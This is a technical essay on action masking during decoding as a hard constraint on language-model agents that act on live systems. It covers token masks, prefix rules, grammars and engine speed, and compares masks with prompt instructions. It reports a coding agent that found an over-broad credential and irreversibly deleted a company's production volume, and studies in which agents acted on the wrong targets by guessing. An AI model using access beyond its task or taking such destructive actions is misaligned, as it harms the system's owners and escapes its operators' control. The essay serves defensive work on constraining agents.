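# Action masking during decoding for language-model agents on live systems

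## How a model's text becomes an action on a live system

A language-model agent combines a language model, which produces only text, with software that finds commands in that text and runs them. Such agents edit code, handle customers' refunds and look after servers. Action masking restricts an agent while the model is still writing. At each step, software sets to zero the probability of any piece of text that would complete a command the agent's operator has ruled out.

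One example is an operations agent, which looks after a company's servers and has six tools. `list_services` returns the running programs and the storage each one uses. `restart_service` stops a program and starts it again, and `scale_service` changes how many copies of it run. `delete_volume` deletes a volume, which is a unit of storage that a service can attach like a drive. `delete_snapshot` deletes a saved copy of a volume. `ask_operator` sends a question to a human. The agent's one rule is that it must not delete a volume that is in use, meaning that a service has it attached.

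The rule is less simple than it looks, because whether a deletion breaks it depends on which volume the command names and what has that volume attached at that moment. The rule does not forbid the deletion tool itself, since clearing away leftover volumes is part of the job.

### From scores to text

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the example of "unhappiness", which may split into "un" and "happiness", while a common word such as "the" is one token. A typical vocabulary has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Tool names are also split into tokens. One model might produce `delete_volume` as "delete", "_vol" and "ume", and another as two pieces. The person who names the tool doesn't choose where the name is split.

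At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In roughly the notation of *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), with ℓ(v) for the logit of token v and the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w))}$$

Suppose the operations agent is about to name a tool and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "restart" with 3, "delete" with 2 and "ask" with 1. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by the total gives 67%, 24% and 9%. A routine called the sampler then draws one token at random with those probabilities. So this agent would begin a deletion about one time in four, even though the model scored "restart" higher. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats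 the computation for the next one.

Operators can change how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax; at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "delete" falls from 24% to about 12%. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.9 would keep "restart" and "delete" and discard "ask", the only one of the three that leads to a human. These settings depend on the scores, not on what a token will do as part of a command. Softmax never gives a finite score a probability of exactly zero, so a token that completes a forbidden command can still be drawn unless something excludes it. A mask excludes barred tokens by replacing their logits with minus infinity before the draw.

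### From text to a tool call and back

At some point the tokens add up to something like this:

```
{"name": "delete_volume", "arguments": {"volume_id": "vol-17"}}
```

A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, which software parses and executes. Many models open a tool call with a reserved token that has no other use. Roitman recommends this practice because it draws an unambiguous boundary between reasoning and action. The software won't delete vol-17 just because the model's reasoning includes a remark that deleting it would free some space. In *VISTA* (2026), a system in which a model plays interactive games, only a structured call can trigger a tool.

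Other agents use a looser format. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), an environment for testing agents, supports structured calls but also has a mode in which the model writes Python code that can call the tools as functions, and the software runs that code. Code is better suited to loops and conditions, but it is harder to constrain, since a single loop can delete fifty volumes while the name `delete_volume` appears only once in the text. The structured mode also includes a tool for running code, so a well-formed call can contain a whole program in its argument.

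*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full cycle in five rules. It separates three components: the language model, which maps one string to another; a tool runner, which executes calls and holds the state of the tools; and a runtime, which translates between the other two.

1. *Infer*: the model receives its input and generates an output.
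2. *Invoke*: the runtime extracts a tool call from the output and adds a record of it to the model's input.
3. *Execute*: the tool runner runs the call against the current state, which yields a result and a new state.
4. *Feedback*: the runtime turns the result into text and appends it to the input, after which *Infer* applies again.
5. *Terminate*: if the output contains no tool call, its text goes to the user and the session ends.

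When the operations agent receives an alert about low disk space, its first output might be a call to `list_services`. The result becomes part of the input and shows that vol-17 is attached to the order database and vol-23 is not attached to any service. The second output calls `delete_volume` on vol-23, the tool runner deletes the volume, and a confirmation is added to the input. The third output is a short report to the user that contains no call, so the run ends.

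The model has no direct access to the servers. It works only from text about them, which was accurate, at best, when the tool ran. In a long run, the model may lose some of that text too. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the software around the model checks after every tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a size limit and, if so, compacts it before the next round. By the time the agent deletes something, the line about who has vol-17 attached may be an hour old or may have been left out of a summary. Some designs have the agent act in small steps to limit this drift. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the same loop to physical machines, allows exactly one call per turn, on the grounds that the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

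### What makes a system live

In the scheme of Kamath and colleagues, only the *Execute* rule changes the state of the tools. This is a fair description of a test environment, where the agent is alone and the experimenter can reset everything afterwards, but not of a live system, meaning one in real use. On a live system, other people and programs share the state with the agent and change it on their own schedule, and some effects may be impossible to undo.

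In their critical review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) put the boundary in much the same place. They point out that replicas of websites make experiments repeatable by leaving out the people whom a cancelled booking or an edited document would affect. Success on a replica is therefore weak evidence about safety on live accounts. The operations agent shares its system with other people, so a colleague can attach vol-23 to a new service ten seconds after `list_services` reported it free. None of the five rules describes that event. The agent's input still lists vol-23 as free, but deleting it, which would have been harmless a moment ago, now breaks the rule.

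*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for reversing a change and restoring a system exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An order database could meet the first two requirements but fail the third once a customer sees an error page and buys elsewhere.

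Undoing an agent's action can also destroy changes that other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on small local files and databases. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original bytes but erased what another writer had added since the copy was made. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created left the database looking as it had before the agent acted, but deleted a row that someone else had added to the table. The writers took turns and never wrote during a rollback, so the tests don't cover simultaneous changes, which are harder to handle.

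The same work includes a catalogue of 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to agents, graded in five classes from R0 to R4. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, 115 are in the class whose effects are hardest to recover from. The grades are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the catalogue, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The exact share is therefore unreliable, but these results suggest that irreversible tools are not rare.

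### Token, tool call, action, effect

Discussions of agent safety often confuse tokens, tool calls, actions and effects. A token is a piece of text such as "delete". It determines little about the action, since `delete_snapshot` and `delete_volume` may both begin with it. A tool call is the finished text, and an action is the tool and argument values it specifies. Two calls that differ only in their spacing specify the same action, but calling `delete_volume` on vol-17 is a different action from calling it on vol-23, and only the first breaks the rule. The effect is the resulting change in the live system, which here would be a missing disk and an order database that no longer responds.

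The last distinction mattered in the spring of 2026, when a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production volume at its cloud host, Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access credential on the user's machine and sent a one-line web request to delete the volume. The credential covered everything in the account, far more than the work required. Railway's programming interface ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas a person deleting the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reconsider.

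According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent's project configuration contained explicit safety rules. Critics told him he had allowed the agent too much access, but he replied that the agent had found the access itself. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway (2026) reports that it has since changed its interface. Since 1 May, the same request only schedules a volume for deletion, and the customer has 48 hours to reverse it. The same action can therefore have a different effect when the live system's owner changes how it responds, even without any change to the agent. A rule about actions controls effects only through that response. The PocketOS request was also a general-purpose web command, so a restriction on calls to a tool named `delete_volume` would not have matched it.

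### Where a rule can act

The rule about volumes in use can enter the process at four places.

- **The input.** The operator can write the rule into the standing text that the model receives before every task, which is where the software in *Agents' Last Exam* puts its behavioural rules.
- **The token choice.** Software can mask the tokens that would complete a forbidden call, which takes that continuation out of the possible outputs altogether, whereas a prompt, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, only shifts probabilities.
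- **The finished call.** Ordinary code can inspect the complete call and refuse to run it, an arrangement found in *Agentao* (2026), where the model may propose an action and the runtime determines whether it goes ahead.
- **The live system's own permissions.** The storage platform can deny the agent's credentials the right to delete, much as Amazon's Bedrock service, in the survey *Beyond Training* (2026), leaves the limits on tools to the access management of Amazon's cloud.

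Zhu and Cai argue that the model's proposal, the surrounding software's decision and the service's final authorisation should be kept separate, because a call can be valid in form and still be wrong, and a series of individually permitted calls can add up to something nobody would have permitted. Masking acts on the proposal while the model is still writing it. *Decode-Time Grammars* claims only a guarantee about what the decoding procedure can emit. For the operations agent, that would mean that no call to delete vol-17 can appear in the output the mask covers. Vol-17 could still be deleted if the software that computes the mask lacked the information that the order database had it attached, if something changed before the deletion ran, or if the agent had another route to the disk.

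## How a forbidden action becomes a set of forbidden tokens

Masking adds one operation between the model's scores and the sampler. At each step, software works out the set A of tokens that may come next, and every token outside A belongs to the mask. In the notation of *Attention Meets Reachability*, the software adds 0 to the logit of each token in A and minus infinity to the logit of every other token, then applies softmax as usual:

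$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v) + m(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w) + m(w))}, \qquad m(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in A \\ -\infty & \text{if } v \notin A \end{cases}$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked token drops out of the sum and the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. The masked token's probability is exactly zero, however high a score the prompt has produced for it. In the earlier example, "restart", "delete" and "ask" had scores of 3, 2 and 1. If the software masks "delete", the probabilities become 88% for "restart" and 12% for "ask". If it instead changed the score of "delete" to 0, the agent would still begin a deletion about 4% of the time, because the exponential of 0 is 1.

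Finding A is harder than applying the formula, because the rule is about volumes and A is a set of word fragments.

### One score per action

Masking was common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, before anyone applied it to agents that write text. A game-playing program often has one score for each possible move, in which case A is the list of legal moves. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, point out that earlier work usually described the technique in only a few sentences. They illustrate why games need it with Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 possible actions, many of them invalid at any given moment.

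Researchers tested masking in a small strategy game where agents earned points by harvesting resources. Some agents had a mask over the choice of which unit to command and which to attack. Others could choose any unit and, in most versions, lost points for invalid choices. On the largest map, of 24 by 24 squares, a random choice of unit to command was valid about 0.3% of the time. The masked agents averaged 40 points on all four map sizes, which counted as solving the task. The unmasked agents solved it only on the smallest map, at one of four penalty settings, and averaged no more than 1 point on any larger map.

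Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from trained agents. Average scores fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. The mask had blocked these choices but hadn't taught the agents to avoid them, because a masked action contributes nothing to the training update for its own score, so training never pushes that score down. An agent may therefore choose forbidden actions if an operator switches off its mask.

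These games discard illegal moves, so an error in A wastes a turn, and the main benefit of masking is faster learning. A live storage platform, however, may carry out a deletion that its owner's rule forbids, so an error in A could destroy the order database.

A language model has no single score for "delete vol-17". *Learning to Transpile AMR into SPARQL* (Bornea, Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, 2021) describes a case halfway between games and free text. Its model turned questions into database queries by choosing a sequence of actions, most of which had their own special symbol in the vocabulary. At each step, a state machine set the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity. For some steps it also looked up which relations the database held for the relevant item and masked all others, so the mask depended on current data as well as on the format. PICARD, an early system for constraining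 generated text, parsed the output incrementally and rejected invalid continuations.

### The prefix rule

Let L be the set of complete texts that count as allowed calls. For the operations agent, L contains a call that deletes the free vol-23 but none that deletes vol-17, which is in use. A token may come next if there would still be some way to finish with a text in L. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) treats ordinary tokens and the tokens that stop generation separately. With u for the text so far and s(v) for the spelling of token v, its definition amounts to this:

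$$v \in A \iff \begin{cases} u\,s(v)\,z \in L \ \text{for some text } z & \text{if } v \text{ is an ordinary token} \\ u \in L & \text{if } v \text{ stops generation} \end{cases}$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that decoding with this mask is sound, meaning that any output that ends with a stop token is in L. If L contains at least one call, the empty text can be extended to an allowed call, and every ordinary token in A keeps this possible. A stop token enters A only when the text so far is a complete member of L, so any output that has stopped is allowed.

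Soundness alone is too weak a requirement, since a mask that permits only `ask_operator` would satisfy it. *ChopChop* (2025) therefore pairs it with completeness, which requires the mask to leave every allowed text possible. An unsound mask blocks too little and could let the agent delete vol-17, while an incomplete mask blocks too much and could stop it from deleting vol-23.

The proof holds only if the software computes A exactly at every step, the sampler draws only from A, and generation finishes. The mask doesn't ensure that generation finishes. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can reach its token limit first, leaving an output that is invalid because it is incomplete, even though every prefix could have been extended into a valid one.

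A truncated tool call is usually harmless because the software that runs calls can't parse it, but it becomes dangerous if that software tries to repair it. Suppose the limit cuts off a call at `"vol-2`, one character short of vol-23. A parser that adds the missing quotation mark and brackets would produce a call to delete vol-2, a different volume that may well be in use. The proof doesn't cover this call, because the model never finished it. The safe response to a truncated call is to discard it.

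### The example, token by token

Suppose every volume is in use. The rule then bars `delete_volume` altogether but still allows `delete_snapshot`. Both names begin with the token "delete", so the software must leave it open. Once the model has written "delete", the software masks "_vol", which leads only to the barred name, and leaves "_snap" open. The mask therefore applies at the first token after which the text could no longer become an allowed name. If the operator also barred snapshot deletion, no allowed name would begin with "delete", and the software would mask that token from the start.

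Masking "delete" immediately in every case would over-block, because the agent could no longer delete snapshots. The agent could also still delete volumes if the vocabulary contained "del" and "ete", since those two tokens spell the same word.

Under the actual rule, the token that determines whether the call is forbidden comes later, in the volume's name. In this example, vol-17 is again the only volume in use, and both vol-23 and vol-170 are free. The table shows some of the tokens the mask allows and blocks as the model writes the call.

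| End of the text so far | Some tokens still open | Some tokens in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `"name": "` | "restart", "delete", "ask" | "format", which begins no tool's name |
| `delete` | "_vol", "_snap" | "_serv" |
| `"volume_id": "vol-` | "23", "17" | "99", which begins no free volume's name |
| `vol-17` | "0" | the closing quotation mark |
| `vol-170` | the closing quotation mark | "1" |

The software leaves the token "17" unmasked because it could also lead to vol-170. It prevents the deletion of vol-17 one step later by masking the quotation mark that would end the name there. Some vocabularies have tokens that span this boundary, such as one containing both 17 and the quotation mark. That token would complete the forbidden name, so the software would have to mask it a step earlier.

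Forbidden token sequences can't practically be listed one by one because the same text can be split into tokens in too many ways. The name `delete_volume` has 13 characters and 12 gaps between them, so there are 4,096 ways to split it. A given vocabulary contains the pieces for only some of these splits, but a model can produce any of those. The prefix rule avoids the problem by checking the text that the tokens spell, however it is split. As *GRID* (2026) notes, two vocabulary entries can have the same spelling but different identification numbers, and the mask works on the numbers, so it has to cover both entries.

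The same action can also be written in several ways. JSON, the usual format for tool calls, lets a writer replace a character with a numeric code, so `vol-\u00317` names the same volume as `vol-17`. A mask that searched for the forbidden string would miss the coded version. This is a good reason to define L by what is allowed, because if L lists only the exact spellings of free volumes, the mask excludes the coded version like any other unlisted text.

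### Automata and grammars

L may contain too many texts to list, so the software needs a compact way to track which endings are still possible. The simplest is a finite automaton, a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The text may end at any state marked as accepting. The volume names above need only a small automaton. After `vol-`, an arrow for 2 leads towards `vol-23` and an arrow for 1 leads towards `vol-170`. The state after `vol-17` has an arrow for 0 but none for the quotation mark.

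To test a token, the software starts in the current state and follows the token's characters one at a time. If a character has no matching arrow, or if the token ends in a state that can't lead to an accepting state, the software adds the token to the mask. An automaton has a finite number of states, so the software can compute the mask for every state in advance and look it up while the model is writing.

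In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) generated such constraints automatically from the machine-readable documentation of web services. They translated each service's permitted addresses, request types and arguments into regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, then had models write requests under these constraints. On a benchmark of 395 tasks for Slack, Asana and two Google services, the constraints eliminated illegal addresses, request types and arguments. The share of correct requests rose by an average of 209% when the model wrote the whole request, and by 143% when the address and request type were given. The remaining mistakes were ones the documentation permits, such as choosing a legal but incorrect argument.

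A finite automaton can't track arbitrarily deep bracket nesting because its fixed number of states limits how many open brackets it can count. Tool arguments can contain objects inside objects, so general-purpose engines often use context-free grammars, whose rules allow a part to contain further parts of the same kind. The corresponding machine, a pushdown automaton, adds a stack. It puts an item on the stack when a bracket opens and removes one when a bracket closes. Whether a closing bracket is allowed then depends on what is on the stack.

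The same L can have many grammars. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that they all produce the same mask at every step, although some can require far more computation than others. In one comparison of two equivalent grammars, the extra work per token stayed constant for one and grew with the square of the text's length for the other. An engineer can therefore rewrite a slow grammar without changing what the agent may do, as long as the new version describes the same texts.

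### Leaving the reasoning free

An agent may need to mention `delete_volume` in its reasoning or in messages to users, for instance to ask the operator whether it can delete vol-17. Only a properly formatted call runs anything, so systems usually apply the grammar only inside a call and leave other text unmasked. Some evidence suggests that this can also improve accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) held a model's reasoning fixed and constrained only the answer that followed, which generally gave better answers than leaving both unconstrained.

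*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a mask engine with a construct called TagDispatch. The engine starts by accepting ordinary text while checking for any of a list of tags, such as a marker that opens a call to a named function. When the model completes a tag, the engine switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments and masks every token the grammar doesn't allow. When the call is complete, the engine goes back to accepting ordinary text.

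With this design, leaving the tag for `delete_volume` off the list may not block the tool. In the ordinary-text mode that Li and colleagues describe, the engine treats an unlisted tag as more text and allows it. If the runtime still recognises the tag, it will run the call with no mask on its arguments. A safer configuration applies the grammar after the opening that all calls share, and puts the choice of tool inside that grammar. The mask then covers every text that the runtime would treat as a call, from the tool's name onwards.

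### Dead ends and backtracking

If the mask is exact and the vocabulary can spell every character, the model can't reach a position with no allowed continuation, because each token in A leaves at least one way to finish. In practice, the sampler can still have no token to draw. *Constrained Decoding* assumes that at least one permitted token has a positive probability at each step, because otherwise the calculation would divide by zero.

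The order of operations can break this assumption. In the earlier top-p example, only "restart" and "delete" passed the filter. If the software applies that filter first and the mask then bars both tokens, none remain. If it applies the mask first, "ask" is the only token left and receives all the probability. If no token remains anyway, the software should abandon the call and return an error, because lifting the mask for even one step would undo the guarantee.

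Collura and colleagues address the other way generation can fail to finish, which is running out of tokens. Before generation begins, their software estimates how many tokens it takes to reach a valid ending from each position in the grammar. During generation, it rejects any token that would leave fewer tokens in the budget than the estimate requires, so the model has to start closing brackets in time. They prove that their decoder returns at least one valid output whenever the budget covers the estimate for the starting position. The estimates can be too high, so the decoder may reject some endings that would have fitted.

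A harder problem arises when an allowed continuation exists but the model gives it almost no probability. In the table, the model could write "17" when the closing quotation mark that would come next is masked. If the model had given the quotation mark 99% and "0" most of the rest, the mask shifts most of the probability to "0". If the model then writes "0", the agent deletes vol-170. The call breaks no rule, since vol-170 is free, but the agent's reasoning may have given no grounds for deleting that volume. An ordinary mask acts only on the next token, so it can't undo the earlier choice of "17". For the same reason, masking is not equivalent to conditioning the model's output on obeying the rule.

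Backtracking lets the software reconsider an earlier token. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a code-generation case where the model had written "matrix" and then gave a 99.59% probability to "rank", which was invalid there. Plain masking would have scaled up the remaining 0.41% by a factor of more than 200. *AdapTrack* instead uses these probabilities in a random draw that determines whether to keep "matrix" or go back and replace it with another token. For the operations agent, going back to the point before "17" would let the model choose vol-23, and going back further would let it ask the operator instead. Backtracking is safe only if the call has not yet run.

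### Speed

Operators would be tempted to switch off a mask that noticeably slowed the agent. The obvious method tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, which for Gemma 3 would be 262,000 tests per generated token. With a general-purpose parser, the worst-case computation for a single mask is proportional to the size of the vocabulary times the cube of the text's length, according to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026).

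Engines avoid checking most tokens individually at each step. Guidance AI's llguidance engine arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If no allowed text continues with "_v", one failed check eliminates "_vol", "_volume" and every other token on that branch. *XGrammar* (Dong, 2024) instead divides the vocabulary into tokens that the engine can judge in advance and tokens that depend on the context. Only the context-dependent tokens need checking while the model writes, and the reported speed-up over existing engines was up to 100-fold.

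For an agent, the time to prepare a grammar can matter more than the time per token. The list of free volumes changes, so the operations agent may need a new grammar for every call. Li and colleagues designed XGrammar-2 for such cases. In their tests, it prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. It saves time by reusing parts that grammars share. When each request had 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, no two requests had the same complete grammar, but the engine could reuse about 80% of the parts.

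The remaining delay is small. In a test on a large collection of JSON formats, XGrammar-2 took about 126 microseconds to compute a mask. In another test from the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 96 tokens a second, or roughly one every 10 milliseconds. Computing such a mask for each token would therefore add about 1% to the generation time, even if the engine did none of the work in parallel. End-to-end tool calling with XGrammar-2 came within 6% of its speed without constraints.

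Comparisons between engines are less trustworthy because the engines' developers run most of them. According to its documentation, llguidance takes about 50 microseconds per token with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues measured about 250 microseconds for the same engine with one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 with another. The grammars differed, which could explain much of the gap.

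A separate team, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), has since removed the token-by-token checks. Their method, described in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, works out in advance which stacks permit which tokens, so a single pass over the current stack yields the complete mask. It computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. The preparation can take a long time for complex grammars, so the method suits fixed formats better than rules that change with every call. The paper also describes an engine called SynCode, which looks only a limited distance ahead when it checks a token and therefore accepts some invalid ones. This may cause a syntax error in ordinary code generation, but a safety mask should avoid the shortcut because it would lead to under-blocking.

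### Models that do not write from left to right

Everything so far assumes a model that adds one token at a time to the end of the text. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions in each round. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, show that a separate mask for each position isn't enough, because tokens that are valid individually can form an invalid combination.

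Suppose vol-13 and vol-27 are free and vol-17 is in use by the order database. The first digit may be 1 or 2, and the second may be 3 or 7. A model that draws the two digits independently can pick 1 and 7, producing vol-17, even though each digit passed its own mask.

Dang and Ermon's solution draws all the positions jointly from the combinations that a finite automaton accepts. On a benchmark of function calls, their method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most probable output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. It added less than 5% to the time taken.

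Their method can't handle unlimited nesting because it relies on finite automata. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) handles context-free grammars by trial and error. For each token the model proposes, the software tries several ways of filling the blanks before it, and keeps the token only if one of them gives a beginning that the grammar can complete. If the model keeps proposing tokens that fail, a recovery step takes a beginning that has already passed and adds one valid token. Dang and Ermon object that methods based on rejecting proposals can't guarantee a valid result within a fixed number of attempts, since acceptable proposals may be extremely rare.

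## How a mask differs from an instruction, a removed tool and a gate

The operator of the operations agent could skip grammars and automata altogether and add one sentence to the agent's standing text: "Never delete a volume that is in use." This costs almost nothing and works with any model. The argument that it isn't enough has three premises:

1. An instruction is part of the input, so it can make a forbidden call less probable but doesn't set the probability to zero.
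2. Everything else in the input affects that probability too, and some of it may push the other way.
3. An agent makes many calls, so a small chance of a violation on each one becomes a large chance overall.

An instruction therefore can't be a hard constraint, which is a rule that gives a disallowed action zero probability in the output it covers, whatever the prompt says. This conclusion doesn't depend on the point about many calls, but that point is the main reason an operator should care about it.

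### When an instruction does reach zero

In many agents, an instruction can reduce a token's chance of being chosen to zero. Softmax leaves every token some probability, but the sampler may then discard the unlikely ones. Suppose the agent may not delete anything for now, so every call that begins with "delete" is forbidden. In the earlier example, "restart" had a score of 3, "delete" 2 and "ask" 1. If the instruction lowers the score of "delete" to −1, its probability falls from 24% to 1.6%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 then keeps "restart" and "ask", which together have 98% of the probability, and drops "delete". The agent can't begin a deletion at this step, just as if a mask had barred it. Under greedy decoding, the agent can't choose "delete" if another token has a higher score.

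The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose an alert warns that the disk will be full in two minutes, and the score of "delete" rises back to 2. The sampler now keeps "delete" and drops "ask", and the agent begins a deletion 27% of the time. A mask would block the token whatever its score. Truncated sampling can give a low-scoring token a probability of exactly zero, but the score still depends on the whole input, so the premise holds only in a weaker form, that an instruction doesn't guarantee a probability of zero.

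### Text that competes with the instruction

The input that contains the instruction also contains the user's request, tool results and the agent's earlier calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the influence of one kind of competing text, the record of a call that has just failed. Agents normally keep the failed call and its error message in the input so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake.

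Gumaan tested six models of between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. For each test item, Gumaan computed the probability of a particular wrong call before the attempt and after the input included the failed call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the input. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the increase remained on a logarithmic scale.

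An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably reduce repeats. In the two models tested, it multiplied the probability of a repeat by about 1.07 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.23). Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error cut that probability by a factor of about half a million across all six models.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. One version of the agent had the added instruction. Another had a ban in the decoder. When the text so far matched all but the last token of a failed call, the decoder masked that token.

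| Version of the agent | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Ban in the decoder | 8% | 12% | 42% |

On matched tasks, the ban lowered the repeat rate by 23 percentage points, with an interval of 10 to 38 points. The instruction lowered it by 17 points, but the interval ran from a 44-point fall to a 12-point rise, so the test doesn't establish that the instruction reduced repeats. A later passage in the paper states that the instruction increased repeats, which contradicts the paper's table.

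The instruction helped the agent solve more tasks, for reasons Gumaan leaves open, but the ban didn't. In one run under the ban, the agent added fragments of the error message to the failing call as an extra argument, which made it a different call that failed in the same way.

A correct ban should have eliminated exact repeats, but this one missed some. It blocked a list of token sequences, while repeats were counted from the parsed text, and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Other repeats occurred when the token limit cut generation short. The prefix rule avoids the first problem because it checks the text that the tokens produce. The missed repeats did little harm in practice because the parser rejected every call that got past the ban.

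These results come from small models, and only one of them worked freely. Within each model family, the pull towards repetition was weaker in larger models, and Gumaan declines to predict whether it persists in large ones. The study shows how other text can override an instruction, but it does not show how often agents break safety rules, because repeating a failed call is wasteful rather than dangerous.

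Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports the opposite experience from building Manus, a commercial agent that runs on much larger models. Ji says that leaving failed calls in the input made Manus less likely to repeat them, but gives no measurements. Gumaan's free-running test partly supports this. When the software deleted failed calls from the input, exact repeats rose to 80%, because greedy decoding gives the same output whenever the input is the same.

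### How small risks add up

If each call breaks a rule with probability p, and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n calls is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 calls violates a rule, the formula gives about a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 calls (1 − 0.999^1000). According to Ji, a typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls, so a similar agent would make 1,000 calls in 20 tasks.

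A real agent's calls aren't independent, and this can greatly change the chance of at least one violation. Suppose each block of ten calls has a 1 in 1,000 chance of consisting entirely of violations and otherwise contains none. The rate per call is still 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 calls still produce one violation on average. But the chance of at least one falls to about 10%, because violations now come ten at a time.

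The randomness may come from the inputs rather than the sampler. With greedy decoding, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means that one input in a thousand leads to a violation, and the risk accumulates as the agent processes new inputs. Someone who controls part of the input, such as the author of a web page that the agent reads, could search for inputs that cause violations.

Models in 2026 may follow instructions far better than earlier models did, as a defender of instructions could argue. Where they do, p is smaller and the argument weakens in proportion. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of a violation in 1,000 calls is only 1%. But it rises to 63% after 100,000 calls, which a company with many agents could reach quickly. The chance is always about 63% when the number of calls equals 1/p, so a model a hundred times as reliable can make a hundred times as many calls at the same overall risk.

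A very low violation rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a violation. For 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 trials, and they would have to resemble the inputs the agent will meet on the live system. With a mask, the rate is zero because of how the decoder works, so nobody has to estimate it by sampling, although the software still has to compute the right mask. An instruction to a good model may be enough for an action that is easy to reverse, but deleting the order database's volume is not easy to reverse.

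### Vague requests and a deleted database

An operator who relies on instructions also has to think of everything the instructions should contain. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a university team led by a different Ji, tested what happens when a request leaves something out. Its benchmark has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale code branches or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

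Every task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the target belongs to a contained system or a shared production one. The researchers ran five combinations of agent software and model in isolated containers, with no human approval of individual actions. Their code then compared the system's state before and after each run and checked the differences against a list of what the agent should and shouldn't have changed.

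Agents changed the wrong object, went beyond the intended scope, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives these percentages as shares of all runs, but many runs ended without any action, and the actual share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%. The most active combination, which used DeepSeek-v4, had the most fully correct runs and the most violations.

Results depended most on how precisely the prompt identified the target. When the prompt named a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. That figure fell to 8.6% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fitted. Wording that placed the target on a shared production system barely changed how often agents acted (64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% on contained systems).

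None of these tasks tested whether an agent would break an explicit prohibition, so the violation rates can't be used as p in the formula. They show that text implying a need for caution had little effect on these agents, which often filled gaps by guessing. Across combinations, agents refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs and ended 1.7% to 44.5% of runs with a question to the user. Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are their makers' smaller versions, so the strongest models may do better.

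A mask wouldn't supply the missing facts either. If a user asks the operations agent to delete "the old volume" and neither vol-23 nor vol-170 is in use, a mask built from the rule against deleting volumes in use would still let the agent delete either one.

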